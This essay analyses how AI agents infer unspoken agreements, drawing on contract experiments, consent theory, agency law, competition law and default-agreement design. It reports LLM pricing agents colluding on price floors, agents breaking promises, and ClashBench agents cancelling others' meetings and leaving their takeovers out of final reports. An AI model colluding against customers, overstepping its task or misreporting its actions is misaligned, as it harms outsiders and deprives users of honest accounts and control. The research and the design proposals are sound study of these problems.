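Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what enforcement adds to promises. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. Players who reach the goal get 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and the others get nothing.

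Players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but when the time comes a player can refuse or may have run out of chips. The researchers compared this game of bare promises with versions in which the players could first negotiate one of three contracts:

- **Tile contract:** the players list the squares they will pay for, and a program transfers the chips. A player who cannot pay scores zero.
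- **Conversation contract:** the players make the same kind of deal, but nobody turns it into a list. A judge model rereads the conversation at each move and decides whether the deal covers it.
- **Points contract:** each player can promise up to 20 of its points to the other on reaching the goal, and the program transfers them at the end.

Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. In the table, joint reward is a share of the maximum, and the last column counts only promises that no contract covered.

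| Contract | Joint reward | Both reach the goal | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Tile | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Conversation | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

The tile contract helped, although the players remained about as unreliable as before. They made 38 percent fewer unenforced promises because the program handled the most important squares. Models varied widely around these averages. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent.

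The effect also depended on the board. On independent boards, where each player could reach the goal alone, joint reward was high under every contract. On mutually dependent boards, where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the tile contract and only 46 percent with the conversation contract. Both of these contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade for the rest. They traded less under the conversation contract, and they cited the existing deal in 94 percent of refusals, compared with 74 percent under the tile contract. A vague agreement can evidently make agents believe they have agreed on more than they have.

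On asymmetric boards, where only the weaker player needed help, the tile contract raised that player's average reward by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Without a contract, no game on these boards left both players better off than they would have been alone, and with contracts only 6 to 10 percent did. The stronger player therefore often had little reason to sign.

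The points contract did more to discourage broken promises than to raise the joint reward. On mutually dependent boards, it reduced defection modestly. On some boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, so the player who holds that colour may no longer need its partner by the time the partner has to cross. Players in this position broke their promises 30 percent of the time without a contract and 21 percent of the time with a points contract, which gave them a stake in the partner's arrival.

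Agents can sometimes avoid the risk of a broken promise by swapping at once. When Wyse and colleagues let players exchange chips immediately, average joint reward without any contract was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for promises. On asymmetric boards, both players did better than they would have alone in 20 percent of games with immediate exchange and in none with promises. CT-Bench used fairly old and mostly small models, so the differences between arrangements are better evidence about current agents than the rates themselves.

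### How an unspoken agreement can hold

Melkonyan and colleagues argue that some simulated agreements can bind self-interested parties, in the sense that each has reason to follow them. They call the resulting obligations tacit commitments. The standard argument implies instead that simulated agreements are the least likely to be kept, because no promise or enforcer backs them.

In one of their examples, a motorist stops at a petrol station on a road with no police nearby. Filling the tank costs the attendant 4 and is worth 8 to the motorist, and the price is 6, so each gains 2 from a sale. If the motorist drives off without paying, the attendant can start a fight in which each loses 10. Fighting at that point would only add to the attendant's loss, so backward induction predicts that he won't fight, the motorist won't pay, and the attendant therefore won't fill the tank.

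The two could instead infer an agreement that covers the whole encounter, including a fight if the motorist doesn't pay. If she expects a fight with probability *π*, she gets 8 − 10*π* on average by not paying and 2 by paying, so she does better to pay if *π* is above 0.6. This requires her to believe that the attendant would act on the agreement when it no longer benefits him. Melkonyan and colleagues suggest that anger makes such threats credible between people, but people often don't carry them out. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 or with each other. Those who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time. At that rate, the motorist would do better not to pay, because she would get 3 on average instead of 2.

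Some agreements need no outside threat because cheating can do only limited damage. For example, two farmers could help each other with the harvest on alternate days, or one could help the other for the first half and then hope for help in return. A cheat could take only one day's work under the first plan, but half a harvest's work under the second. Virtual bargainers judge a plan by its worst payoff, so they choose to alternate days.

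The same reasoning supports cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma that both players know will last *n* rounds. In the version that Melkonyan and colleagues use, each round costs both players 1 if they cooperate and 7 if they defect, and a lone defector loses nothing while the other player loses 10. Suppose the players agree to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The most profitable way to cheat is to wait until the last round, so the worst payoff for a player who keeps the agreement is

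*−(n − 1) − 10 = −(n + 9)*

If both defect throughout, each gets −7*n*. With two or more rounds, even the agreement's worst case is better than this. Over ten rounds, the worst case is −19, compared with −70 for mutual defection. In a single round it is −10, compared with −7, which is why virtual bargaining still predicts defection in the one-off dilemma.

By this reasoning, the caterer should expect to lose the last payment and sign only if the contract would be worth having without it. Smaller and more frequent instalments would reduce that loss. Two agents that never speak can also choose a safe arrangement this way if they can divide an exchange into many small steps, because neither then has to trust the other with much at once.

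However, the parties must not work out the agreement afresh at every step. Melkonyan and colleagues show that if they do, each will consider only what lies ahead, and cooperation unravels in both the petrol station game and the repeated dilemma. This is a practical danger for software, because an agent that starts each step with no memory, and simulates what the parties would agree to from then on, would have no reason to punish a motorist who has already driven off. The agent can avoid this without having stored the original plan. It can work out what the parties would have agreed to before the encounter began, provided it knows how the encounter began and what has happened since.

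### The comparison nobody has made

No experiment described so far had the same agents carry out the same task under both a simulated and a stated agreement. In ContractSim, every agent received a written contract, and in CT-Bench the players negotiated all their contracts. The closest evidence comes from Anwar and Georgalos, who varied whether people could chat with GPT-5.2 before playing. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat and in 84 percent when they could chat once before the first round. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one more percentage point. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, and the model rarely defected first.

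With the payoffs in that experiment, players who permanently punish a defection can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is above 0.35, and the actual chance was 0.8. Cooperation was therefore possible without talk, and the chat presumably helped people settle on it. But nobody asked the silent players whether they had inferred an agreement. Some may have inferred one and broken it, while others may never have inferred one. The people in this experiment were playing for themselves, not for a principal.

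It is hard to guess whether language models would keep explicit or simulated agreements more often. Stating an agreement removes doubt about its terms, and an agent may give weight to its own promise. But virtual bargaining rules out agreements that are too easy to exploit, which negotiators may still accept. If agents kept simulated agreements more often, it might be only because those agreements were easier to keep.

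A fair test would therefore hold the terms fixed. One group of agents could negotiate a catering contract, a second could infer one without sending messages, and a third could be given the terms. The researchers would compare only cases in which all three groups had the same terms and the same amount to gain by cheating. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether negotiating makes an agent more likely to comply. Two agents in the second group might infer different terms and each act in good faith, so each would need to write down its inferred terms privately before acting. The researchers could then tell a misunderstanding from a breach.

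## Consent of the people represented and harm to outsiders

Suppose both agents infer a meeting at 10:00 and B's principal doesn't turn up. A's principal may complain that she broke an agreement, and she can reply that she never made one. Set out in steps, her reply is:

1. People have a duty to keep an agreement only if they agreed to it, in person or through someone they authorised.
2. Agents that simulate an agreement send no offers and no acceptances.
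3. Working out that someone would accept an offer is not the same as that person accepting it.
4. So a simulated agreement gives nobody a duty to keep it.
5. If people ought to follow its terms anyway, the reason must be something else, such as that the terms are fair.

The philosopher John Rawls defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes and convictions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, the second player would surely have accepted a rule that such a hand be abandoned. Dworkin argues that saying this is only a vivid way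 of saying that the rule is fair, and that the player's hypothetical agreement would count for nothing if he could show that the rule was unfair.

If someone had raised the matter beforehand, the player might also have given in only because he badly wanted to play. Dworkin thinks the player is then lucky that nobody did. This is awkward for virtual bargaining, which gives the stronger party a better outcome because the weaker one would have given in.

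In another of his examples, you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. B's hidden conflict at 10:00 is similar. The simulation leaves out the conflict, so it shows what B's principal would have accepted if she had been free at 10:00, which she was not.

The second premise can be challenged when the agents have dealt with each other before. If they have split delivery costs equally in ten sales and B accepts an eleventh delivery without comment, accepting it may be a way of agreeing to the same split. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) classes such tacit consent as actual consent, because the person has done something that signals it. This argument relies on past dealings, so it does not apply to a first encounter.

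### Fair terms and binding terms

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent does not bind. If you promise someone $25 to weed your garden, he may demand the money once he has done it. But if he weeds it unasked, he may not demand $25 on the ground that you would have agreed to pay it, even if he is right. Stark argues that hypothetical consent is still useful because, in her main case, the state, it can show that a principle is justified, although forcing people to obey the principle needs a further ground.

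The same division helps with agents. Suppose an agent holds a customer's $200 deposit on a van and works out that the two sides would agree to a $60 charge for a stain. That may be good evidence that $60 is fair, but it does not by itself entitle the agent to keep the $60, because keeping the money enforces the charge.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines the fifth step more closely. He compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion and have just as much to gain from it. One would consent because she wants to live, and the other would refuse on religious grounds. The doctor has some reason to treat them differently, which suggests that hypothetical consent matters even though the first patient's wish to live seems to justify the transfusion directly. The doctor needs to know only that she would consent, not whether she would do so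 from fear, love of life or the hope of finishing a philosophy paper.

Enoch concludes that consent protects both a person's interest in being treated in line with her own deep commitments and her right to have the last word. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve the first but not the second. In his example, his daughter withholds the salt at dinner for the sake of his health. This threatens no deep commitment of his, but once he insists, the decision is his. He adds that contracts seem to be much more about having the last word, which may be why Dworkin's objection is so convincing in that context.

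### An agent that could have asked

Many simulated agreements need nobody's consent. When agent A enters a 10:00 meeting in its own principal's calendar, it doesn't need permission from B's principal. Consent becomes an issue when an agent acts on something that belongs to the other side.

Suppose A's principal has paid for a desk that is due on Friday. B predicts that she would accept Monday delivery in return for $10, so it moves the delivery and refunds her $10 without asking A, which would have cost about a cent. Suppose also that B's prediction is correct.

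Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can help justify giving an unconscious man a transfusion, since if he would have agreed, he has lost nothing by not being consulted. But B, unlike the doctor, could have asked. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. The buyer of the desk could feel the same way about her Friday. Asking would also have shown B whether its simulation was correct, which matters because B gains from an error in its own favour.

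An agent need not ask every time it can. In another of Enoch's examples, which he owes to Tom Dougherty, you gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop. You could call out first, but the stakes are so low that a good guess about what he would want seems enough. B could likewise move a delivery from 2:00 to 2:10 without asking the buyer. Moving it from Friday to Monday without asking is harder to justify, and if she has already refused Monday, a simulation in which she accepts it does not justify the change. Levine and colleagues, who favour simulated bargaining in many cases, consider actual bargaining particularly important in new situations that involve several parties and need a definitive agreement.

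### Whether the agent's yes is the principal's

If B does ask, another program answers. Suppose A's principal has told it to buy a desk for at most $140, with delivery this month. If A accepts an offer of $120 with delivery on Friday, its principal has consented in advance to a class of deals that includes this one. But if A also signs her up for a $5 monthly care plan because she would probably like it, A is relying on its own principal's hypothetical consent. Explicit negotiation has then only shifted the guessing from B to A, and A's guess may be poor, as many were in the Project Swap book exchange.

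Under the law of agency in common-law countries, an agent binds its principal if she gave it authority, in words or by giving it a job that implies authority, or if she adopts an unauthorised deal afterwards. It can also bind her if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that it had authority. If she tells a seller that A handles her furniture purchases but privately tells A to stop at $140, she may have to honour a deal at $150. Because the law protects the seller's reliance on what she said, A's agreement can bind her even if she did not consent in the sense that matters to Enoch.

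Courts developed these rules for human agents, and a program is not a legal person, so it may be more natural to treat A as the principal's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for wrong advice the chatbot gave a customer about refunds.

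A principal therefore has good reason to set limits that do not depend on the model following instructions. A payment account can refuse anything above $140, and the software can block subscriptions or hold unusual terms until she approves them. Showing the seller these limits, for example in a signed mandate, stops it from claiming that it trusted the agent's authority. But a mandate for "up to $140" also reveals her reservation price. It would be safer to have a third party confirm that a particular deal is within A's authority, and only after the seller has committed to a price. Otherwise, the seller could check one price after another and soon find the limit.

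Principals can also authorise the simulation itself. Stark distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent to something that may or may not happen. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still in the shop has actually agreed, even though the drive may never happen. Similarly, the users of a marketplace could agree that their agents will settle small matters by applying a stated rule to stated information. The results would then rest on an actual agreement, and Dworkin's objection would not apply unless an agent used a different rule or left out information the users had agreed to include.

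### Prices that other people pay

An agreement can be unacceptable to other people it affects even if both principals fully consent to it. The Nash bargaining solution depends only on the parties' own gains, so if the parties are two sellers, it leaves out their customers' losses.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

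Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is harder to judge because the company published no price levels. Sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices when they compete fiercely, so matching prices alone do not show that buyers paid more.

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how exchanging messages affected the prices set by two firms run by GPT-4. The firms set prices over hundreds of rounds, in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the price that maximised joint profit was 8. Without messages, they settled at about 7 by round 400. With messages, they were making price agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended up near 8. The researchers ran each version only five times, with a model that is long out of date.

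AI sellers that cannot communicate do not always charge high prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where buyers and sellers both made offers, sellers that could not communicate stopped pricing above the competitive level after ten rounds. Sellers that could communicate kept asking for higher prices, although they made less total profit over the 30 rounds.

### How virtual bargainers could raise a price

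Melkonyan and colleagues explain how sellers might raise prices together without messages, threats or repeated dealings. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell similar products. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 42 − 2*p* + *r* units. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's price, both charge 14. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 21.

The table gives one firm's profit when it keeps to the agreed price. The lower figure in each row is the firm's worst payoff, which virtual bargainers use to judge an agreement.

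| Agreed price | Rival complies | Rival responds selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 392 | 392 |
| 15 | 405 | 393.75 |
| 18 | 432 | 378 |
| 21 | 441 | 330.75 |

At 21, a selfish rival would cut its price to 15.75 and leave the loyal firm with less than it earns under competition. At 15, the rival's best response is 14.25, and the loyal firm still earns slightly more than 392. A selfish rival facing a price of *p* charges (42 + *p*)/4, so the loyal firm's profit is then

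*p × [42 − 2p + (42 + p)/4] = p × (52.5 − 1.75p)*

This is highest when *p* is 15. From an agreement at 18 or 21, either firm could raise its worst payoff by dropping to 15, so those agreements are not feasible. The only feasible ones are 14 and 15, and the firms choose 15. In general, if the rival's price has a weight of *c* in a firm's sales and the firm's own price has a weight of *b*, the inferred price is

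*(4b² − c²) / (4b² − 2c²)*

times the competitive price. Here it is 15/14, or about 7 percent higher. As *c* approaches *b*, which means that the products are closer substitutes, it rises towards 50 percent.

The result is different when firms choose output instead of price. Suppose each firm's price is 30 minus twice its own output minus its rival's output. Two selfish firms each produce 6 and earn 72. If both cut output to 5, each would earn 75. But if only one cuts to 5, its rival does best by producing 6.25, and the first firm earns 68.75. A selfish rival responds to a price rise by raising its own price by a smaller amount, but it responds to a cut in output by producing more. Virtual bargainers with equal bargaining power therefore stay at 6.

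This fits the experiments that Melkonyan and colleagues cite, in which people collude more over prices than over quantities. The price of 7 in the GPT-4 study also lies between the competitive and fully collusive prices. But the firms in that study took 400 rounds to reach it, so they may have learned it from each other's moves rather than by inferring an agreement.

### Whether anyone enforces the high price

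Economists often reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms sustain by threatening to punish a price-cutter. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such threats by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished the cut. Others followed rules of thumb that changed when the experimenters changed the currency unit. One small untrained model charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned about 13 percent of the competitive profit.

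Tran and Yu trained some copies of a small model against a rival that copied the model's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. Both kinds of trained model earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with themselves, so the price alone could not be used to tell which kind of seller had set it. Only the models trained against the undercutting rival would punish a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs.

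*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and colleagues, who concluded from agents' written plans and pricing that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation. In Tran and Yu's tests, most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Both findings could be true, since a seller that wrongly expects retaliation will still keep its price high. Virtual bargainers who infer a price of 15 would also pass the test for enforcement, because their agreement contains no punishment, but their customers would still pay 15 instead of 14.

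High prices also depend on the market and on how developers set up the agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model sellers charged 36 percent above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. When they competed with a simpler kind of learning algorithm, prices stayed near the competitive level. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and occasionally chose a range of prices.

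### Why competition law looks for an agreement

European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the main American provision covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, but the firms must knowingly cooperate instead of competing, which usually requires some contact between them. Similar prices can be evidence of such cooperation, but the European Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that they prove it only if no other explanation is plausible.

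The main reason is that a firm cannot help noticing its rivals' prices. A petrol station can see the price across the road and knows its competitor will respond to any cut. A court could hardly order it to set prices as though it did not know this. Prices may also rise together because costs have risen, and a judge who punished firms for high prices alone would have to decide what the right price was. An order not to make agreements is much easier to understand and obey.

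This leaves a gap for agents that simulate an agreement. Two sellers' agents can each infer a price of 15 without any contact, and Melkonyan and colleagues note that authorities typically need evidence of explicit discussion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that enforcement against tacit collusion is based on conduct because executives' reasoning, like that of AI agents, can't be verified. That is a fair point about what harms consumers, but charging a high price is usually not illegal on its own unless the firms are dominant. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for their own results because collusion has a specific legal meaning.

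The gap does not cover every case in which agents don't communicate with each other. If competing companies agree to use agents that will infer a joint price, the companies themselves have made an agreement. Companies can also make contact through a shared platform. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies had taken part if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it.

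An agent's own records might also help an investigator. An agent might leave a note working out what price it and a rival would agree to charge, which a human manager would rarely do. The note would be evidence of one seller's reasoning, but not of contact between the two. Tran and Yu add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Their method, which forces a price cut in a copy of the market, does not depend on that reasoning.

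### Letting rival sellers talk

Agents collude more easily when they can talk to each other, as the faster agreements and higher prices in the GPT-4 study show. Their messages also make collusion easier to detect, since an investigator could quote the agents' price floors from Anthropic's private channel. Whether customers are better off overall depends on what happens after collusion is detected.

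Wu and colleagues found prices of 6 under competition, about 7 when sellers could not exchange messages and about 8 when they could. Suppose an authority has probability *d* of catching sellers that communicate, and restores the competitive price when it catches them. Customers then pay 8 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 7 if *d* is above 1/2. But when the researchers closed the channel after 400 rounds, prices stayed between 7 and 8 for the next 200. If the authority only stops the messages, customers pay at least as much as they would have if the sellers had never communicated. A large fine might deter sellers from communicating, but that would lower the price only to about 7.

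This is a reason to close private channels between competing sellers and to address price coordination without messages by other means, such as limiting what agents can see of their rivals' prices. But some messages between competitors are harmless. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) treats pooled orders from a supplier and transfers of stock as neutral. It counts a message as explicit collusion only if the message proposes or accepts specific terms for what the agents sell to customers, and those terms would harm outsiders such as customers or excluded competitors. For coded messages, the test is whether a reasonable competitor would change its retail strategy after reading them. A monitor could apply these tests to a logged channel, but not to conversations that each agent simulated privately, because those leave no messages to read.

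## Acting on a default agreement and negotiating disputes

Two agents can act on a simulated agreement as long as nobody objects, and negotiate when somebody does. The simulated agreement is then a default agreement, and moving from it to explicit negotiation is called escalation. Levine and colleagues would have a system choose between simulating and bargaining by weighing accuracy against effort. If the other side can object to the default, it makes part of that choice, and it may know something the system does not.

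In the meeting example, agent A would go through these steps:

1. A works out the bargain from what both sides know, and gets 10:00.
2. It estimates how confident it should be, for instance by repeating the calculation with other plausible values for B's gains and counting how often 10:00 still wins.
3. If it is confident enough for the stakes, it acts or announces what it is about to do. A calendar entry is easy to undo, so A can enter 10:00 at once. Before it moved somebody's delivery, it should make an announcement and wait.
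4. B has until a stated time to object, and names the term it objects to and the reason.
5. The agents negotiate that term, here the hour, and leave the place and length of the meeting alone.
6. They record what they settled and why, so that the next simulation can start from it.

A's announcement is already a message, and it resembles an offer that B accepts by staying silent. It therefore binds B's principal only if the principals agreed beforehand that silence would count as acceptance. B may also be silent because it was not running when the message arrived, so A should get an acknowledgement from B before doing anything it can't undo.

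No published experiment appears to have tested this whole sequence. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly and carry their trust in one another from game to game, but they don't start from a simulated agreement. The evidence for the design comes from experiments on its separate steps and from contract law, which has long used defaults.

### Reasons to escalate

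| Reason to escalate | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several bargains are about equally good | Ties, as when either of two drivers could go first | A clear winner based on wrong numbers |
| The gains are uncertain | Answers that change when the estimates change a little | Facts the agent never considered |
| The stakes are high | Single errors that would do serious harm | Small errors repeated many times, and harm that only the other side can see |
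| The situation is new | Cases without a precedent | Familiar-looking cases in which something has changed |
| The two sides' actions don't match | Different conclusions from the same facts | Mistakes both sides make, and decisions one side makes alone |
| The other side objects | Private information and grievances | People who don't notice a problem or don't speak up |

Most of these checks would miss B's hidden conflict at 10:00. 10:00 beats 11:00 by 42 to 27 on the numbers A can see, little is at stake, and people arrange meetings every day. Uncertainty would lead A to ask only if A had allowed for such conflicts when it estimated B's gains. For example, A would ask if it gave them a 20 percent chance and acted only when at least 90 percent confident. Otherwise B has to object, or the principals may discover the conflict when they fail to meet.

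When the agents are copies of one model, matching actions may not show that the default is good, because both agents may overlook the same fact. Objections are also unreliable, since they require one agent to depart from what the other seems to have settled. The agents in Anthropic's group decisions often kept the decisive fact to themselves, and agents like them would let a bad default stand. A could make an objection more likely by asking B a specific question, such as whether 10:00 has become inconvenient.

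An agent that notices a conflict may still not escalate it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as a lock file, disk space or a meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its own task while the other one failed. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs. When they reported it to the user, they still interfered before the user could decide in 65.6 percent of cases, and waited for a decision in 19.4 percent. One agent needed a room for a client meeting, cancelled the recurring team meeting that occupied it, and told the user only that the client meeting was booked. In about a third of successful deliberate takeovers, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report.

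Every case in the benchmark contained a conflict, so these rates do not estimate how often agents do this at work. But they are relevant to the third step of the design. Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the 44.5 percent rate only to 38.2 percent. Xie and colleagues recommend stronger controls than prompts, including tools that track who owns what. For a default agreement, the calendar or payment system could itself delay an announced change until the time for objections has passed.

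### Default terms in contract law

Contracts often leave something out. A court then supplies a default term, which applies unless the parties agreed on something else. The court usually picks the term they would probably have agreed to, which saves them from negotiating it. An agent that simulates a bargain does much the same, except that it acts before a dispute and is usually on one side of the bargain.

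In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) points out that the parties have no joint will to copy when the missing term is the price. The standard theory assumes that both parties want whichever terms create the largest surplus, because they can adjust the price to compensate the side that a term burdens. But the price only divides the surplus, so the seller wants it higher and the buyer wants it lower. A gap often means that they tried to agree and failed.

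One of his cases, *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, resembles an escalation. Two large companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore, and its price formula stopped working. The Ohio court found that any rate between $5.00 and $7.44 a ton was reasonable, and ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate the future price. The contract continued, but the companies had to settle the one term that a court could not infer from their intentions.

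Ben-Shahar proposes that courts fill such gaps by estimating how the parties' bargaining power would have divided the surplus. He admits that this seems unfair, but argues that a default favouring the weaker party is futile if the stronger one can contract around it. Virtual bargaining favours the stronger party for the same reason. Similarly, if a marketplace set a low default price to help buyers, sellers would often object, because in the sale where both sides' values run from 0 to 1, a seller expects more than twice as much from negotiating as from an inferred price of 0.3.

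A default can also be unattractive on purpose. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for a rule that gives a party a reason to reveal information it would rather withhold. The standard example is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A miller sent away a broken crankshaft to have a new one made, the carrier was several days late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the two sides had not contemplated such a loss when they made the contract. Economists read this rule as encouraging a miller with an unusual amount at stake to tell the carrier, who can then take more care and charge for it.

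Johnston (1990), in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules*, doubts that a default rule will lead a miller to tell a carrier how much depends on a delivery, because this also reveals how much he would pay for it. The carrier may avoid the subject too, since selling protection against delay means admitting that delay is likely. Johnston reviewed hundreds of cases spanning about 120 years and found few in which anyone claimed to have made the disclosure that the theory predicts. He does not regard this as conclusive, and millers who disclosed their risks and agreed on cover may have had less reason to go to court.

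Agents would face the same problem. Suppose a buyer needs her desk on Friday for an event on Saturday, and by default the seller owes nothing for a late delivery. Her agent has a reason to mention the event, but the seller's agent could respond by raising the price. A fixed surcharge for guaranteed delivery would avoid this if the seller published the surcharge before learning which buyers needed the guarantee.

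The 10:00 default already works as a penalty default for B, because B's principal gets only 2 if B says nothing about the conflict. This gives B a reason to speak but doesn't encourage it to be truthful.

### What happens if an objection fails

Even when the parties negotiate, the default affects the result. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, describe this effect in divorce, where they estimate that courts hear contested disputes in probably less than a tenth of cases. But each spouse can insist on going to court, so neither will accept less than a court would give them. If the law awarded custody to every mother and two weekends a month to every father, a father who wanted more time would have to offer something in return, such as money. The expected ruling is therefore a bargaining endowment, something each spouse has when the negotiation starts. It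 is less certain how strongly this endowment shapes real settlements, and *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a small interview study of recently divorced people, treats this as an open question.

A default agreement is an endowment of this kind only if it stays in force when talks fail. In the meeting example with a real conflict, the default of 10:00 is worth 7 to A's principal and 2 to B's, while 11:00 is worth 3 to A's principal and 9 to B's. If B's objection cancels the default, both principals get nothing unless the agents agree, and Nash's rule picks 11:00. If the default stands until the agents agree on something else, A's outside option is 7, so A should refuse to move to 11:00, which is worth only 3 to its principal.

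B's principal would then have to pay for the change. Treat the gains as money. Moving to 11:00 gains her 7 and costs A's principal 4, so any payment between 4 and 7 leaves both better off. Nash's rule, with the default as the outside option, picks the payment *t* that maximises

*(t − 4) × (7 − t)*

which is 5.5. If B had no conflict, its principal would gain only 3 from the move, less than the 4 needed to compensate A's, so a false report would not pay. The drawback is that B's principal bears the whole cost of a conflict she may not have been able to avoid. A's agent could also exploit its position by exaggerating how inconvenient 11:00 is.

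An unclear default can also put a cautious party at a disadvantage. Mnookin and Kornhauser note that courts decide custody by standards as vague as "the best interests of the child", so the spouses cannot be sure what they would get. A parent who dislikes risk may settle for less than half of the child's time rather than risk getting none. A father may also pretend to want custody to frighten the mother into accepting less money. If two agents can't tell which default would apply, a cautious principal faces the same pressure to accept less.

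### Objecting without a grievance

Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.9 and the default price is 0.5, so she gains 0.4. If her agent objects, there is a 90 percent chance that the seller agrees to 0.35 and a 10 percent chance that the sale falls through. Objecting costs her 0.02. She can then expect

*0.9 × (0.9 − 0.35) − 0.02 = 0.475*

This is more than 0.4, so her agent should object even though she has nothing to complain about. She would become indifferent only if the cost rose to 0.095.

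A cost that high would also stop people with good reason to object. A buyer who values the item at 0.45 would lose money at the default price but gain from a sale at 0.35. On average, objecting brings her 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 before costs, so she would object at a cost of 0.02 but not at 0.095. A flat charge deters her more than the first buyer because she has less to gain from a lower price.

The seller gives way in this example only because a failed objection ends the sale. Suppose the item costs her 0.2 to supply. She gains 0.15 by selling at 0.35, and nothing if the sale ends. If the default price of 0.5 stayed in force, she would refuse the lower price and gain 0.3. But if the default also bound the buyer, the buyer who values the item at 0.45 would have to buy it at a loss.

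The rule could instead let either side leave the deal. The buyer who values the item at 0.9 could then threaten to leave, even though she would lose 0.4 by leaving. The seller can't check the threat, and does better by lowering the price if she thinks the buyer is more likely than not to leave.

Recording the result makes strategic objections more tempting. If the price of 0.35 became the default for ten more sales like this one, the buyer would gain an extra 0.15 on each. With a 90 percent chance of success, this adds 1.35 to her expected gain from objecting, far more than any of the charges discussed so far. The record should therefore include the reason for the change, and the agents should return to the old default when that reason no longer applies.

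### Fees, evidence and limits

A fee that only unsuccessful objectors pay, though it sounds fairer than a flat charge, is useful only if objections without a grievance fail more often than genuine ones. In the example, the buyer without a grievance fails only one time in ten, so the fee would have to exceed 0.75 to deter her.

Suppose somebody reviews objections, and upholds 90 percent of those from the buyer who values the item at 0.45 but only 30 percent of those from the buyer who values it at 0.9. If the reviewer upholds an objection, the price falls to 0.35. Otherwise the default price stands, the buyer can take it or leave it, and she pays a fee *f*. With the cost of 0.02 included, the expected results are

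*value 0.9: 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × (0.4 − f) − 0.02 = 0.425 − 0.7f*

*value 0.45: 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1f − 0.02 = 0.07 − 0.1f*

Any fee above about 0.036 deters the buyer who already gains 0.4 from the default from objecting. The other buyer would still object at any fee below 0.7, so a fee of 0.05 would deter only the first.

How well fees work then depends on the evidence available to the reviewer. A courier's record can show that a desk arrived on Monday instead of Friday, but few documents can show the most a buyer would have paid. Fees will therefore probably work better for disputes about events than about price.

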